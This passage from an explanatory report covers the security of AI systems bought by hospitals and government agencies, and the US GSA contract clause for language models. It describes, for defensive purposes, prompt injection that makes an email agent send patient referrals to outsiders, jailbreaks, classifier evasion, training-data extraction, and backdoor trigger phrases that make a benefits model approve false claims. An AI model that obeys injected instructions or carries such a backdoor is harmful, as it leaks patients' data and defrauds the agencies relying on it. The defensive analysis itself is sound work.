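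Code can do this well for something that can be specified in advance, such as a password. But the hospital can't list every sentence that might identify a patient, so it needs to limit what the agent can do.

The simplest control is to give the agent fewer permissions. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison named the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". The hospital's agent has all three. If it only sorted letters, it would need only read access to new referrals and permission to fill in one field, and it could not carry out the attacker's instruction. The hospital has to set the limit in the agent's login or the mail server's settings, because an attacker's text can override a prompt that forbids outside emails. It also has to block less obvious ways to send data out, such as links, images that load from other websites and DNS lookups.

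If the agent does need to send email, the hospital can keep untrusted text away from the part that sends it. One model, with no tools, reads each letter and fills in a form with the specialty, the urgency and the patient's number. The application rejects any value that isn't allowed. A second model, which can send email, receives only the form. An attacker could still make the first model mark an urgent letter as routine, but couldn't pass a new command to the second. Users may ask for a free-text "summary" box on the form, but adding one would remove this protection.

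Human approval is the remaining safeguard for actions that are hard to reverse. OpenAI tested a policy for when an agent should stop and ask its user, using office tasks with confusing instructions and permissions. The policy cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Astra's data-leak rate was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. Part of the problem may be that the policy is itself an instruction, so the model still has to recognise when an action needs approval. An application can avoid relying on the model's judgement by holding every outgoing email until someone clicks "send".

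The person approving an email must see the real recipient and the full message, because an agent under an attacker's influence might describe them misleadingly. Approving 300 emails a day at 20 seconds each would take 100 minutes, and a tired secretary may soon approve them without reading. The hospital would do better to let the agent email known clinics without approval and require it only for new addresses and attachments.

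Anthropic's "auto mode" automates some of this work. It checks incoming text for injected instructions and also checks the agent's proposed actions, so an attack has to get past both checks. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in the 110 browser scenarios. That is a good result, but the attacks were fixed, and an adaptive attacker could study the checks, which are themselves trained classifiers.

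### What this leaves the buyer to do

These controls depend on facts about the buyer's work. A vendor can train its model to resist injection, but it doesn't know that the hospital's agent never needs to write to an address outside the health service. Someone at the hospital has to decide that, change the settings and check them again whenever staff ask for a new feature. An integrator can do the technical work, but the hospital still has to tell it which actions would cause serious harm.

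Some of this shift is unavoidable, and it resembles how a hospital already decides which employees can open which records. But it also gives vendors an excuse. If a model follows instructions in a malicious letter, the vendor can call the result a configuration mistake, even if the product only let the hospital choose between full email access and none.

In the Copilot case, customers could have reduced the loss by limiting which documents Copilot was able to search, but only Microsoft could fix the flaw. A fair division of responsibility would make the buyer responsible for choosing permissions and the vendor responsible for enforcing them. The vendor would also have to provide logs of what the agent read and did, because the buyer can't investigate a leak from the vendor's servers without them.

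### Jailbreaks, altered inputs and recovered training data

In a jailbreak, unlike most prompt injections, the attacker is the user. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of user attempts to override higher-priority instructions, a category that overlaps heavily with jailbreaks. These attempts came from the GPT-Red tests, and OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's approach in training, so a new attacker may do better. OpenAI also runs a stricter jailbreak test with attackers it kept out of training. These attackers can adapt during a conversation, and the model passes only if all n of the allowed attempts fail.

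Claims of successful jailbreaks also need checking. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher shared supposedly jailbroken answers from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said some had not come from that model and the rest contained only general information already available to the public. A buyer needs to see what a jailbroken model provided, because a jailbreak can get past a refusal without producing anything dangerous.

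Classifiers have a different weakness, called evasion, in which small changes to an input produce a wrong answer. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known example in which faint noise, invisible to a person, made a model label a school bus as an ostrich. The reason is easiest to see in a logistic model like the one described earlier, with pixels as its features. If an attacker can change each of d pixels by at most ε, the weighted total can move by as much as

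> ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. If a simple classifier multiplies each of an image's 784 pixels by a weight and adds the results, and the weights average 0.1 in absolute value, changing each pixel by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 can move the total by 3.9. That is enough to raise a probability from 12% to 87%. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues used this method, with changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, to make a simple classifier of handwritten digits misclassify 99.9% of its test images.

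That attack required knowledge of the model's weights. Attackers who don't know the weights can search for a change to the input that works by sending the model queries. Smith and Ingram caution that attacks from academic papers can fail in real conditions, and that an intruder with access to the surrounding computers often has easier options. For example, a fraudster who can edit the classifier's output doesn't need to disguise the input.

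The last of these attacks recovers training data from a model's answers. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages that its model had memorised word for word. The experiment showed that safety training had hidden memorised text without removing it. Developers have since changed their models and services, so the price is out of date.

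An attacker may learn private information without extracting any text. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record tests whether it was in the training set, usually by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. If the hospital fine-tuned a model only on cancer referrals, a positive result would reveal a patient's diagnosis. Limiting the agent's permissions doesn't prevent this, because the information is in the weights. The hospital has to address the risk before training by removing names and duplicate letters and leaving out records the model doesn't need.

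## Which attacks matter most to which buyer

Few buyers can afford to defend against every attack described so far, so they need some idea of which ones happen, who carries them out and how much they harm the victim. Public records provide only part of this information, because they mix crimes with researchers' demonstrations and over-represent attacks that are easy to notice.

### What the incident records contain

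EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts 68 "real-world case studies" in ATLAS, but not all of them describe crimes. The security company Trend Micro contributed one on how a compromised supplier could poison a model's development pipeline. It is based on a real-world scenario, which is weaker evidence than a victim's report. ATLAS had only 31 case studies at the time, but the increase doesn't necessarily mean more attacks, because MITRE (2026) has also made it easier to submit cases. MITRE has added a filter that separates mature techniques from emerging ones, which helps buyers who want to start with the established threats.

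In one ATLAS case, an attack on a facial recognition system cost a foreign tax authority more than $77 million, according to MITRE (2023).

The AI Incident Database is much larger, with 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026 (*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). But it collects harms of every kind, and most have no attacker. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 of the database's incidents and found that unreliable outputs and bias were the most common problems. Lists of AI threats rely heavily on research instead. Of the 93 threats in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (2025), 55 came from academic papers, 26 from ATLAS and 12 from the AI Incident Database.

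OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks the ten main risks to applications built on language models. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared a vote by about 29 practitioners with 6,639 public records that language models had sorted by type of risk. The practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it came 12th of 20 in the records, with an uncertainty range of 4th to 18th. Leaks of sensitive information ranked near the top of both lists. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.20, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and the margin of error included 0.

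About 95% of those records came from databases of software flaws. An entry there means that someone, often a researcher, found a weakness, not that a criminal used it. Lambros and Wilson could not estimate how many cases of data and model poisoning their method had missed, so they ranked it by the practitioners' vote alone, which placed it among the top five risks on OWASP's 2026 list.

Official threat reports distinguish attacks by criminals and states from those by researchers more clearly, but they mostly cover attacks on ordinary computers. ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, found that 51.3% of the incidents it recorded for 2025 were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic, and 39.5% were unauthorised access. Public administration was the most affected sector, at 31.8%. Political activists account for many of these incidents, and their attacks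 on public websites usually do little damage. ENISA considers ransomware the most harmful in the short term.

*ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) drew on 4,875 incidents, mainly from public sources. The previous edition explains that such counts mislead because ransomware gangs and activists often announce their own attacks, whereas spying campaigns typically come to light between six months and more than four years later.

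### What practitioners report

Surveys can uncover incidents that nobody made public. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever got round their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Two of the five were poisoning and three involved altered inputs, though respondents doubted that two of those three were deliberate. Of the other 19 replies, six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as unauthorised cryptocurrency mining on company computers, and nine were too vague to classify.

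One of the poisoning cases needed no technical skill. A partner company's employees, hired to label training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. They resemble the dishonest records clerk in the hospital's threat statement, and a filter that looks for strange text would probably miss their sabotage.

A second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access. It found that 71.6% kept their training data closed to outsiders. But 48.1% fine-tuned models made by someone else, so an attacker could reach many of them through the base model. The paper also criticised researchers for assuming attackers have more access than is realistic, since in 13 of 16 poisoning papers the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. That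 criticism is somewhat weaker now that experiments have planted backdoors with less than 1%.

The practitioners also estimated, on a scale from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. Their answers formed a bell curve centred on 50, as one would expect if most were guessing, and the researchers discarded the question as uninformative. Both surveys relied on volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America, and predate most of the language-model products that agencies now buy.

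### The attacks compared

| Attack | Use by criminals, states or companies | Main harm to the buyer | Cost to the attacker | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen logins and data breaches | Very common | Lost records, ransom demands | Low, with ready-made phishing kits | A lot, with ordinary security |
| Malicious packages and model files | Several cases on public platforms | An intruder on its computers | Low | A lot, with safe formats and scans |
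| Prompt injection | Attempts on live websites; researchers found the best-known leaks | Leaked data, unwanted actions | As little as one letter | Limit what the system can read and do |
| Altered inputs | At least one very large fraud | Wrong decisions | Depends on access to the model | Check important decisions another way |
| Poisoned training data | Two brief reports in the 2022 survey | Wrong decisions in cases the attacker chooses | About $60 in one estimate, for web data | Control its own records and ask about the base model |
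| Theft of weights | Few public cases | Small, unless the model learned from private data | Possibly millions of dollars for a well-guarded model | Protect the copies it holds |
| Distillation | Large campaigns, according to US developers and agencies | Small, since the vendor bears most of the loss | Many accounts and queries | Very little |

The buyer has the most control over the attacks in the first two rows, and the evidence for them is strong, so it is easy to decide how to handle them.

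Some attacks fall between these categories. If an application looks up documents in a collection before answering, an attacker can poison the collection without touching the training data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an experiment in which an attacker who planted five documents per question succeeded more than 90% of the time. The buyer usually owns the collection and can decide who may add to it.

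### Whether ordinary breaches deserve the money

The case for spending on ordinary security first is that attackers choose the cheapest method that works. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out how organisations should report attacks on AI agents. They write that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise, and have not yet used sophisticated attacks on models at scale. Smith and Ingram agree, but both papers cite the same 2023 study for this claim, so they are not fully independent. Ordinary security also protects more for the same money, because a second login step defends payroll and email as well as the model.

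The opposing argument is that poisoning is missing from the records because victims don't notice it. A ransomware gang has to contact its victim, but a poisoned model keeps working and its occasional wrong answer looks like any other mistake. The evidence may also disappear. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that EU law requires operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, and a slow attack could take longer than that to discover. Poisoning is also cheap to try. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model in an hour for under $100 and left almost no trace.

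A little arithmetic shows how much depends on detection. Suppose n buyers report no poisoning, and each would notice and report an attack with probability d. The highest share of buyers that could have been poisoned, at 95% confidence, is roughly

> r = 3 / (n × d).

A record with no attacks is reassuring only if someone has been checking for them. With 1,000 buyers who would always notice an attack, r is 0.3%, but it rises to 15% if they would notice only one attack in 50.

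But this doesn't show that poisoning is common. The same reasoning would support spending on any threat that nobody can see. Researchers described backdoors in 2017, and even spying campaigns that are slow to surface usually come to light within a few years, so if criminals used backdoors often, more cases would probably be known by now. The lack of cases is only weak evidence, though, because few organisations keep old models and logs to re-examine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes tampering with a model's development as potentially very important, but adds that its feasibility in practice "has not been established". Experts also disagree about whether security measures will be enough to prevent it.

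Attackers' motives are a better guide to which attacks matter to a buyer than the number of incidents. Data poisoning suits an attacker who wants a system to keep running but make particular mistakes for months. A criminal who wants a quick payment has easier options. A buyer should therefore ask who would profit from a specific wrong answer, and whether that person could get the same result by bribing an employee or stealing a password.

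Basic security and AI-specific security overlap. An attacker may need a stolen login to alter training records, so access controls and a log of every change help against both stolen logins and poisoned data. Cheap AI-specific measures, such as safe file formats and narrow permissions, are worth buying alongside basic security. Backdoor scans and repeated training runs cost more, and most buyers can leave them until they have covered the basics, unless someone would benefit from the system's mistakes.

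### Priorities for each kind of purchase

This ranking assumes that the model gives advice and a person makes the decision.

| Priority | Hosted model | Open-weight model installed by an integrator | Model trained or fine-tuned for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Stolen accounts and query logs, because the vendor holds everything staff type in | Malicious code in files and packages, because it gives an intruder access to the buyer's network and is cheap to check for | Theft of the training records, because the contractor holds a complete copy |
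| Second | Prompt injection, because outsiders write much of what the model reads | Prompt injection, because the system may lack the filters a large vendor would run | Altered training records, because a few hundred may be enough and the buyer can control who edits them |
| Third | Poisoning of the vendor's model, because it could do harm but the buyer can only ask for evidence | A backdoor in the downloaded model, because the buyer can scan for one but can't rely on a clean result | Recovery of private records from the model's answers, because deleting the records afterwards doesn't remove them from the weights |
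| Last | Theft or copying of the model, because the vendor bears most of the loss | Theft of the original weights, because they are already public | Distillation, because few rivals would want such a specialised model |

An individual buyer may have good reason to change the order. A defence ministry, for example, might rank poisoning higher in all three columns, since a hostile state has the patience to carry it out and would gain a lot from one wrong recommendation.

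### A model that sorts benefit applications

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model fine-tuned on 50,000 past applications. The model marks each new application "pay" or "investigate", and an officer makes the final decision. Data thieves would want the applicants' bank details, while a fraud ring would want its false claims marked "pay".

If the vendor hosts the model, it receives every application and may also store the training records. Someone who takes over an administrator's account could expose all of this data, so account security and deletion of logs come first. Altered training records come second. The agency can deal with these itself by keeping a signed copy of the records and having a second person approve changes to labels. Applications worded to manipulate the model's output come third, because an officer still reads each claim. The agency can leave preventing theft of the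 weights mostly to the vendor, provided the contract covers the private data the weights contain.

When the model is **installed locally**, the applications stay on the agency's network, so attackers can't get them from the vendor's logs, but the agency becomes responsible for its own servers. Intrusion and malicious files rank first. Altered records remain second, since moving the model doesn't change who labelled the data. Theft of the weights rises to third, because the fraud ring could use a private copy to search for wording that gets a "pay" mark without leaving the record that the same search would leave on a hosted service.

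Next, the agency lets the model approve payments. Suppose the ring has found a phrase that always makes the model answer "pay", either through a planted backdoor or by trial and error, and uses it in 500 false claims worth $900 a month each. When officers made the decisions, they caught 95% of such claims, so 25 got through and the agency lost $22,500 a month. Without the officers, all 500 get through and the agency loses $450,000 a month.

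Manipulated applications, including those with hidden instructions, now come first. Altered training records stay second, but they justify much more spending than before, including on a test like the hospital's. Giving the model more tools would increase the possible harm again. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and saved copies of models can lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's machine.

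The agency can recover much of the lost protection with little extra work by having officers re-examine a random 2% of automatic approvals. On average they would see ten of the 500 false claims, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 24,000. The check also makes poisoning easier to detect, because several false claims with the same odd phrase would point to a fault in the model. Someone who files a single false claim would still escape the check 98% of the time. The check also wouldn't stop a thief who used an officer's stolen login to approve payments directly, unless the agency sampled those approvals too.

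## The US federal clause for language models

A vendor has to protect the benefits agency's logs, or warn the agency about a changed model, only if a law or contract requires it. Many federal agencies buy through contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA) has negotiated. GSA has had a standard clause for language models, 552.239-7001, since October 2026. The clause mainly protects the data the government puts into a model and gets out of it. It also gives buyers useful rights to test a model and learn about changes, but its main terms set no standard for resisting the attacks described so far.

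### How GSA brought the clause into force

GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its published regulation for a category of contracts before finishing formal rulemaking. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, set out the procedure in January, and GSA later updated that memorandum to include the clause. GSA's buyers may use new wording immediately and must use it from its effective date. The wording stays in force until GSA withdraws it, which could happen quickly, or makes it part of the regulation, which requires a public comment period.

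GSA released the final text at the end of September 2026, and its buyers have had to use it in new solicitations since 19 October. For an existing contract, the contracting officer (the official who signs for the government) decides whether to add it. If the officer adds it, the January memorandum calls for "appropriate consideration", so the government may have to give the contractor something in return. A vendor that sells to another agency without using a GSA contract has no duties under the clause unless that agency adopts the wording.

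GSA's supply schedules are long-term contracts that let agencies order on terms already agreed. GSA planned to add the clause to them on 6 November 2026, in an update called Refresh 34, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley. It is unclear whether the update came out on time and included the clause. Even if it did, contracts would not all change on the same day. Writing about the first draft, the law firm Bradley (2026) described a 60-day period in which each contractor considers such a change and can try to negotiate some of the data and intellectual property terms. An agency ordering from a schedule in December 2026 should therefore check the vendor's contract before relying on any of the rights below.

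### From the March draft to the final text

GSA published the first draft on 6 March 2026 as part of a routine schedule update and allowed two weeks for comments, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to all contracts for AI capabilities. It banned foreign AI, including any component that a non-US entity had developed or controlled. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* noted that the ban extended to open-source parts of a model, so one foreign component could have made an otherwise American system non-compliant.

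After industry objected, GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and delayed the clause. It published a second draft on 17 June. In the official notice, GSA (2026) said that the issue was complex and that it wanted more comments before choosing between a deviation and formal rulemaking. It held a listening session in July and received more than 75 comments over the summer.

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
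|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | All AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model will process government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Screened according to risk | Some restrictions remain, with an exception for certain open models and components |
| Other companies covered | Potentially subcontractors and service providers | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data and do AI work |
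| Contractor's share of decommissioning costs | No cap | Up to a percentage chosen by the contracting officer | Up to 25% of the affected order |

The June draft also exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties and gave contractors written notice and time to fix a problem before GSA could end a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Although the draft applied to fewer purchases, PilieroMazza, another law firm, found its obligations far more detailed and enforceable for the contractors still covered.

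### What the clause covers

The final clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an agent or a similar system. It also covers document and office software if the language model is a material part of the product and handles government data. It has no effect when a contractor uses a model only for its own internal work, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. It also has no effect when the government doesn't use a product's language-model features. For example, if an agency buys a word processor and its staff never use the AI assistant, the clause stays in the contract but imposes no duties. Those duties presumably begin when staff start pasting case files into the assistant, so the agency needs to know when that happens.

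The clause covers only language models. If the hospital in the earlier examples were federal, the clause would cover its letter-sorting system, which is built on a language model, but not a model that only reads X-rays, even though an attacker can poison either.

According to Alston & Bird, the June draft defined "government data" as everything the government submits to the model and everything the model generates for it under the contract. The final text excludes some material from the second category, including technical information the system generates about itself and proprietary data belonging to the contractor or a third party. Contractors had worried about losing control of material they brought with them, such as a knowledge base built before the contract.

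The final text also defines "government usage context" as a record, or a group of records, that exists because the government used the model under the contract. It must also reveal how the government works, or support a material inference about its non-public activities, workloads, priorities or methods. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had proposed a very similar test at the July session. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), she welcomed the definition as a clearer line between protecting sensitive information and letting vendors keep their products working well.

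The definition applies to records taken together, so it can cover patterns of use as well as individual queries. Vendors search these patterns for signs of distillation. The clause lets companies that provide hosting, support, security or maintenance see government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. If that limit extends to usage records, a vendor could argue that searching them for distillation is part of security. The agency could reply that the search protects the vendor's property and is not needed to perform the contract. The wording supports either reading, so the agency and the vendor should agree before signing on which records the vendor may keep and for how long.

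The scope of the limit on training is also unclear. The ban described earlier, which OMB's memorandum M-25-22 requires in agency contracts, covers only the training of public or commercial models. A vendor would clearly break it by training its next chatbot on the benefits agency's queries, but a vendor that used those queries to train a distillation detector for its own use might argue that the detector is neither public nor commercial. The agency can prevent that argument by banning all training on its data except for purposes it has approved. GSA's clause helps because it takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click.

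### Learning about violations and changes

A contractor must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours about a material violation of the clause. This is narrower than a duty to report attacks. If an intruder copies case files because the contractor gave too many people access, the contractor has probably violated the clause and must report it. If an AI agent that the contractor set up properly follows a hidden instruction in a letter, the contractor may say there was no violation. An agency that wants both kinds of incident reported needs a separate term for that.

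The contractor also has seven calendar days to report a material change that makes the model less accurate or truthful, materially increases bias in its output, or weakens its safety limits. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) notes that the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so the buyer may get no advance warning. Suppose a vendor updates its model on 1 November and discovers on 20 November that the new version follows instructions in documents more readily. It has until 27 November to tell the agency, which by then may have used the weaker version for almost four weeks. If the vendor does not test for this problem, it may never have to report it.

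The notice must explain the change and its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and what harm the evaluation found. That would help an agency decide which of its own tests to repeat.

Buyers get more warning when a contractor plans to discontinue or replace a model. The contractor must first make reasonable efforts to let the buyer use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. During that time, the hospital could run both versions on the same 1,000 letters and check whether the new one misses more urgent cases. If it does, the hospital can prepare an alternative before it loses access to the old one.

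An integrator can't promise this for a model that another company controls. It must pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the new model as soon as it is available. Zava gives the example of a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic retired on 30 November 2026 after 61 days' notice. An integrator that took the full five business days to pass on the notice would have left its customer 54 days. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals testing service to shut down on the same day, so a buyer that relied on it would have had to rebuild its tests while trying to use them.

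### Testing, stopping and leaving

The government may run its own automated tests on the system as its users receive it, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for this. That is better than testing a demonstration version, which may have different filters or send difficult requests to a different model. The government can test for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, so an agency could test the system with documents that contain hidden instructions or phrases it suspects are backdoor triggers. But this right doesn't include access to the weights, which most of the scanners described earlier need.

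The government can suspend its use of the model at any time. According to Will, the June draft had linked suspension to performance problems and allowed it only until the contractor fixed them. An agency that suspects a backdoor can now stop using the model before investigating, without proving that performance has fallen. It still needs another way to do the work in the meantime, so a benefits agency that has moved its officers to other jobs may find the right hard to use.

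If the government ends an order for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is at most 25% of that order's value. If the benefits agency spends $400,000 on a fine-tuned model and later has to remove it at a cost of $250,000, the contractor would owe up to $100,000 and the agency would bear at least $150,000. Splitting a purchase into smaller orders can lower the cap. If the agency had ordered the fine-tuning separately for $80,000 and ended only that order, it could recover at most $20,000. The cap makes the risk easier for small contractors to price, but it gives large ones only a modest reason to avoid failures that are expensive to clean up. It applies to decommissioning costs, so an agency should check which other terms govern losses from a data breach.

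When the contract closes, the contractor must permanently delete government data and anything it built for the government with that data, unless told otherwise in writing. The clause includes "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", along with copies and backups. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text so that software can search them, and they can reveal something about the original documents. The contractor must also document the deletion. These requirements fill much of the end-of-contract gap described earlier, although a written record can't prove that nobody kept another copy. Zava recommends agreeing on the format of the record before signing, because a contractor might otherwise list only the files the buyer uploaded.

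### Which companies must comply

The June draft imposed duties according to a company's role. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explained in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that its requirements extended through the whole supply chain, even to companies that had no part in the main contract. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called this unworkable for open-weight models, whose developers may have no contract with the integrator. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia suggested instead that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

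GSA largely accepted this. The clause now defines a subcontractor as a company that supplies something in connection with the contract and also processes, transmits or handles government data. The main contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor AI for a model that processes such data. A developer that only posts its weights online has no duties under the clause.

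That is reasonable for protecting data, since the developer never sees any. It works badly against poisoning, because only the developer could have filtered the training data. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence law has the same weakness. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out GSA's clause.

The contractor also has to vet its subcontractors, collect attestations from them and keep records of its checks. Will presents the final standard, "best efforts", as stricter than the "due diligence" in the June draft. The Wiley alert describes it as best efforts to conduct due diligence, which could mean that the contractor only has to try. An agency can avoid that dispute by listing the checks it expects, such as comparing each model file's hash with the publisher's.

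### Objections that GSA met in part

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major objections to the June draft. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule, but GSA did not. PSC had asked for a phased start, but GSA allowed only about three weeks between releasing the final text and making it mandatory for new solicitations. Existing contracts may get more time, since contracting officers can choose whether to change them.

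BSA, a software industry association, wanted the clause to exclude companies that provide a model as a service unless they build and run a custom system for the government. It argued that providers of standard commercial services probably couldn't comply. GSA removed its separate definitions for developers, providers, integrators and operators but did not exclude commercial services. BSA's argument has some force, because a vendor with thousands of customers can't easily run a separate version of its model for each. But agencies buy mostly commercial services, so the exclusion would have left most of their purchases outside the clause.

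The Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other civil society groups objected mainly to the clause's inclusion of "unbiased AI principles", which a July 2025 executive order requires of the models that agencies buy. GSA removed the list of principles and most references to them. The contractor must instead make reasonable efforts to ensure the model prioritizes accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The contractor must still provide documents about the principles on request, and the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content".

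Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final text a significant improvement, though he thought officials could still use it to put political pressure on vendors. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know exactly what "ideological content" meant. A vendor can't tell which test it would have to pass to satisfy this phrase, as is also true of "shall withstand data poisoning". The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, also saw many improvements but said that several terms could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

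### Fully open and open-weight models

BSA had also asked GSA to drop the foreign restrictions on open-source components. GSA responded by distinguishing three kinds of openness. The developer of a *fully open model* publishes its design, weights, code, and training and testing datasets. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights but keeps the training code and data private. An *open-LLM component* is a part with public source code and a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it.

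When a subcontractor supplies or runs an open-weight model, the main contractor must pass on the requirements about foreign origin, ownership or control. It need not do so for a fully open model or an open-source component. Most of the best-known downloadable models are open-weight, including those of the Chinese developers accused of distillation, so the exception covers relatively few products. If a developer publishes a model's weights and training code but keeps its data private, the model doesn't clearly fit either definition.

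There is a security argument for treating fully open and open-weight models differently. A foreign government that can pressure a developer might have it plant a backdoor. With a fully open model, outsiders can search the training data for a suspicious phrase, trace it to its source pages and, in principle, retrain the model to see whether the weights match. Nobody outside the company can do this with an open-weight model. The chance that someone will look may also deter a developer from planting a backdoor.

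In practice the difference is much smaller, because reviewers are unlikely to find a few ordinary-looking poisoned pages without knowing what to look for. A dishonest developer could also publish a clean dataset and release weights trained on a different one. Repeating the training would expose this, but few buyers could afford it. Public data helps some attackers, who can study which websites a developer collects and what gets through its filters.

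The distinction makes almost no difference to leaks of government data, since either kind of model can run on the agency's own servers without sending anything to its developer. Where the model runs and who can see the data matter more than whether the training set is public. Open-source components also deserve some caution, since attackers have repeatedly used public package libraries to distribute malicious code. A better exception would depend on completed checks, such as an independent repeat of the training run or a scan of the exact files delivered.

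### The clause against the main attacks

Unlike the hospital's requirement, the clause doesn't describe an attacker or set a threshold for success. The table shows which of the clause's terms would still help.

| Attack | What helps | What the buyer must get elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | The right to test, notice of worse behaviour, time to compare a new version with the old one | A limit like the hospital's 200 records, evidence about the base model's data |
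| Tampered components | Vetting of subcontractors, requirements on foreign control | Safe file formats, hashes, an AI bill of materials |
| Theft of weights | Deletion of fine-tuned weights at the end | Protection of the weights during the contract |
| Extraction and distillation | Limits on the use of government data and outputs | Any duty to stop outsiders from copying the model |
| Prompt injection | Records of an agent's actions and sources, notice of weaker safety limits | Limits on what the agent can read and do |

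The clause's most useful term against data poisoning is the period for comparing versions, which lets a buyer repeat its tests before a new model takes over. Those tests won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger the buyer doesn't know. The NSA and its partners suggested that suppliers certify that their data is free of known compromised material, but GSA can't easily add this to a standard clause because its acquisition regulation may not require a certification unless federal law allows it. An agency could ask for evidence instead, such as the results of tests on the supplier's filters, which would be more useful than a signed certification.

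The clause protects the hospital's fine-tuned model from theft and copying better than it protects the vendor's base model, which suits the buyer. It has little bearing on extraction, since an outsider who copies a commercial model takes nothing from the government. Extraction matters more when the outsider queries a model trained on government records, and the agency should then write its own limits on access.

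For agents, the contractor must provide a summary of the recorded steps, the sources the system consulted, any switches between models and the human reviewers who had access. The agency gets this through a documented programming interface that includes an administrative audit trail. If a prompt injection in a letter made the hospital's agent send referrals to a stranger, investigators could use the summary to find the letter. But the duty covers only what the system performs and records, so a product that keeps few records will produce a summary with little detail. If a required feature doesn't exist when the government signs, the contractor may provide a temporary substitute while it makes best efforts to build the feature. Zava sensibly advises buyers to request one of these summaries during a trial, so they can see what is missing while they can still choose another product.

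### What M-25-22 and FedRAMP add

Memorandum M-25-22 fills some of these gaps because it calls for testing before signing, and an agency can add its own security tests. GSA's March draft cited the memorandum, and in April 2026 Bradley described the memorandum as directing all agencies towards similar requirements. Agencies that buy outside GSA's contracts may therefore end up with comparable clauses. But the memorandum is addressed to agencies, so a vendor is bound only by what an agency puts in its contract. For military buyers, sections 1512 and 1513 are more specific about the attacks.

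FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, deals with the security of the vendor's computers. Assessors check a service against controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, and other agencies can reuse the results. The controls include access limits, monitoring and repairs to known flaws, so they protect query logs and stored weights against many ordinary intrusions. Since 2025, GSA has given some AI services priority and has been developing FedRAMP 20x, a faster route to approval that relies more on automated evidence.

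A FedRAMP approval applies to a defined set of systems. A vendor may run a new model on an approved cloud before the model service itself has approval, so the agency should ask exactly which systems the approval covers. FedRAMP doesn't cover a model installed on the agency's own servers, so the agency has to assess the security of that installation itself. An approved service can still run a poisoned model, because the assessors examine the computers and the company's procedures but don't search the model's weights for hidden behaviour.

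## European, British and Australian terms

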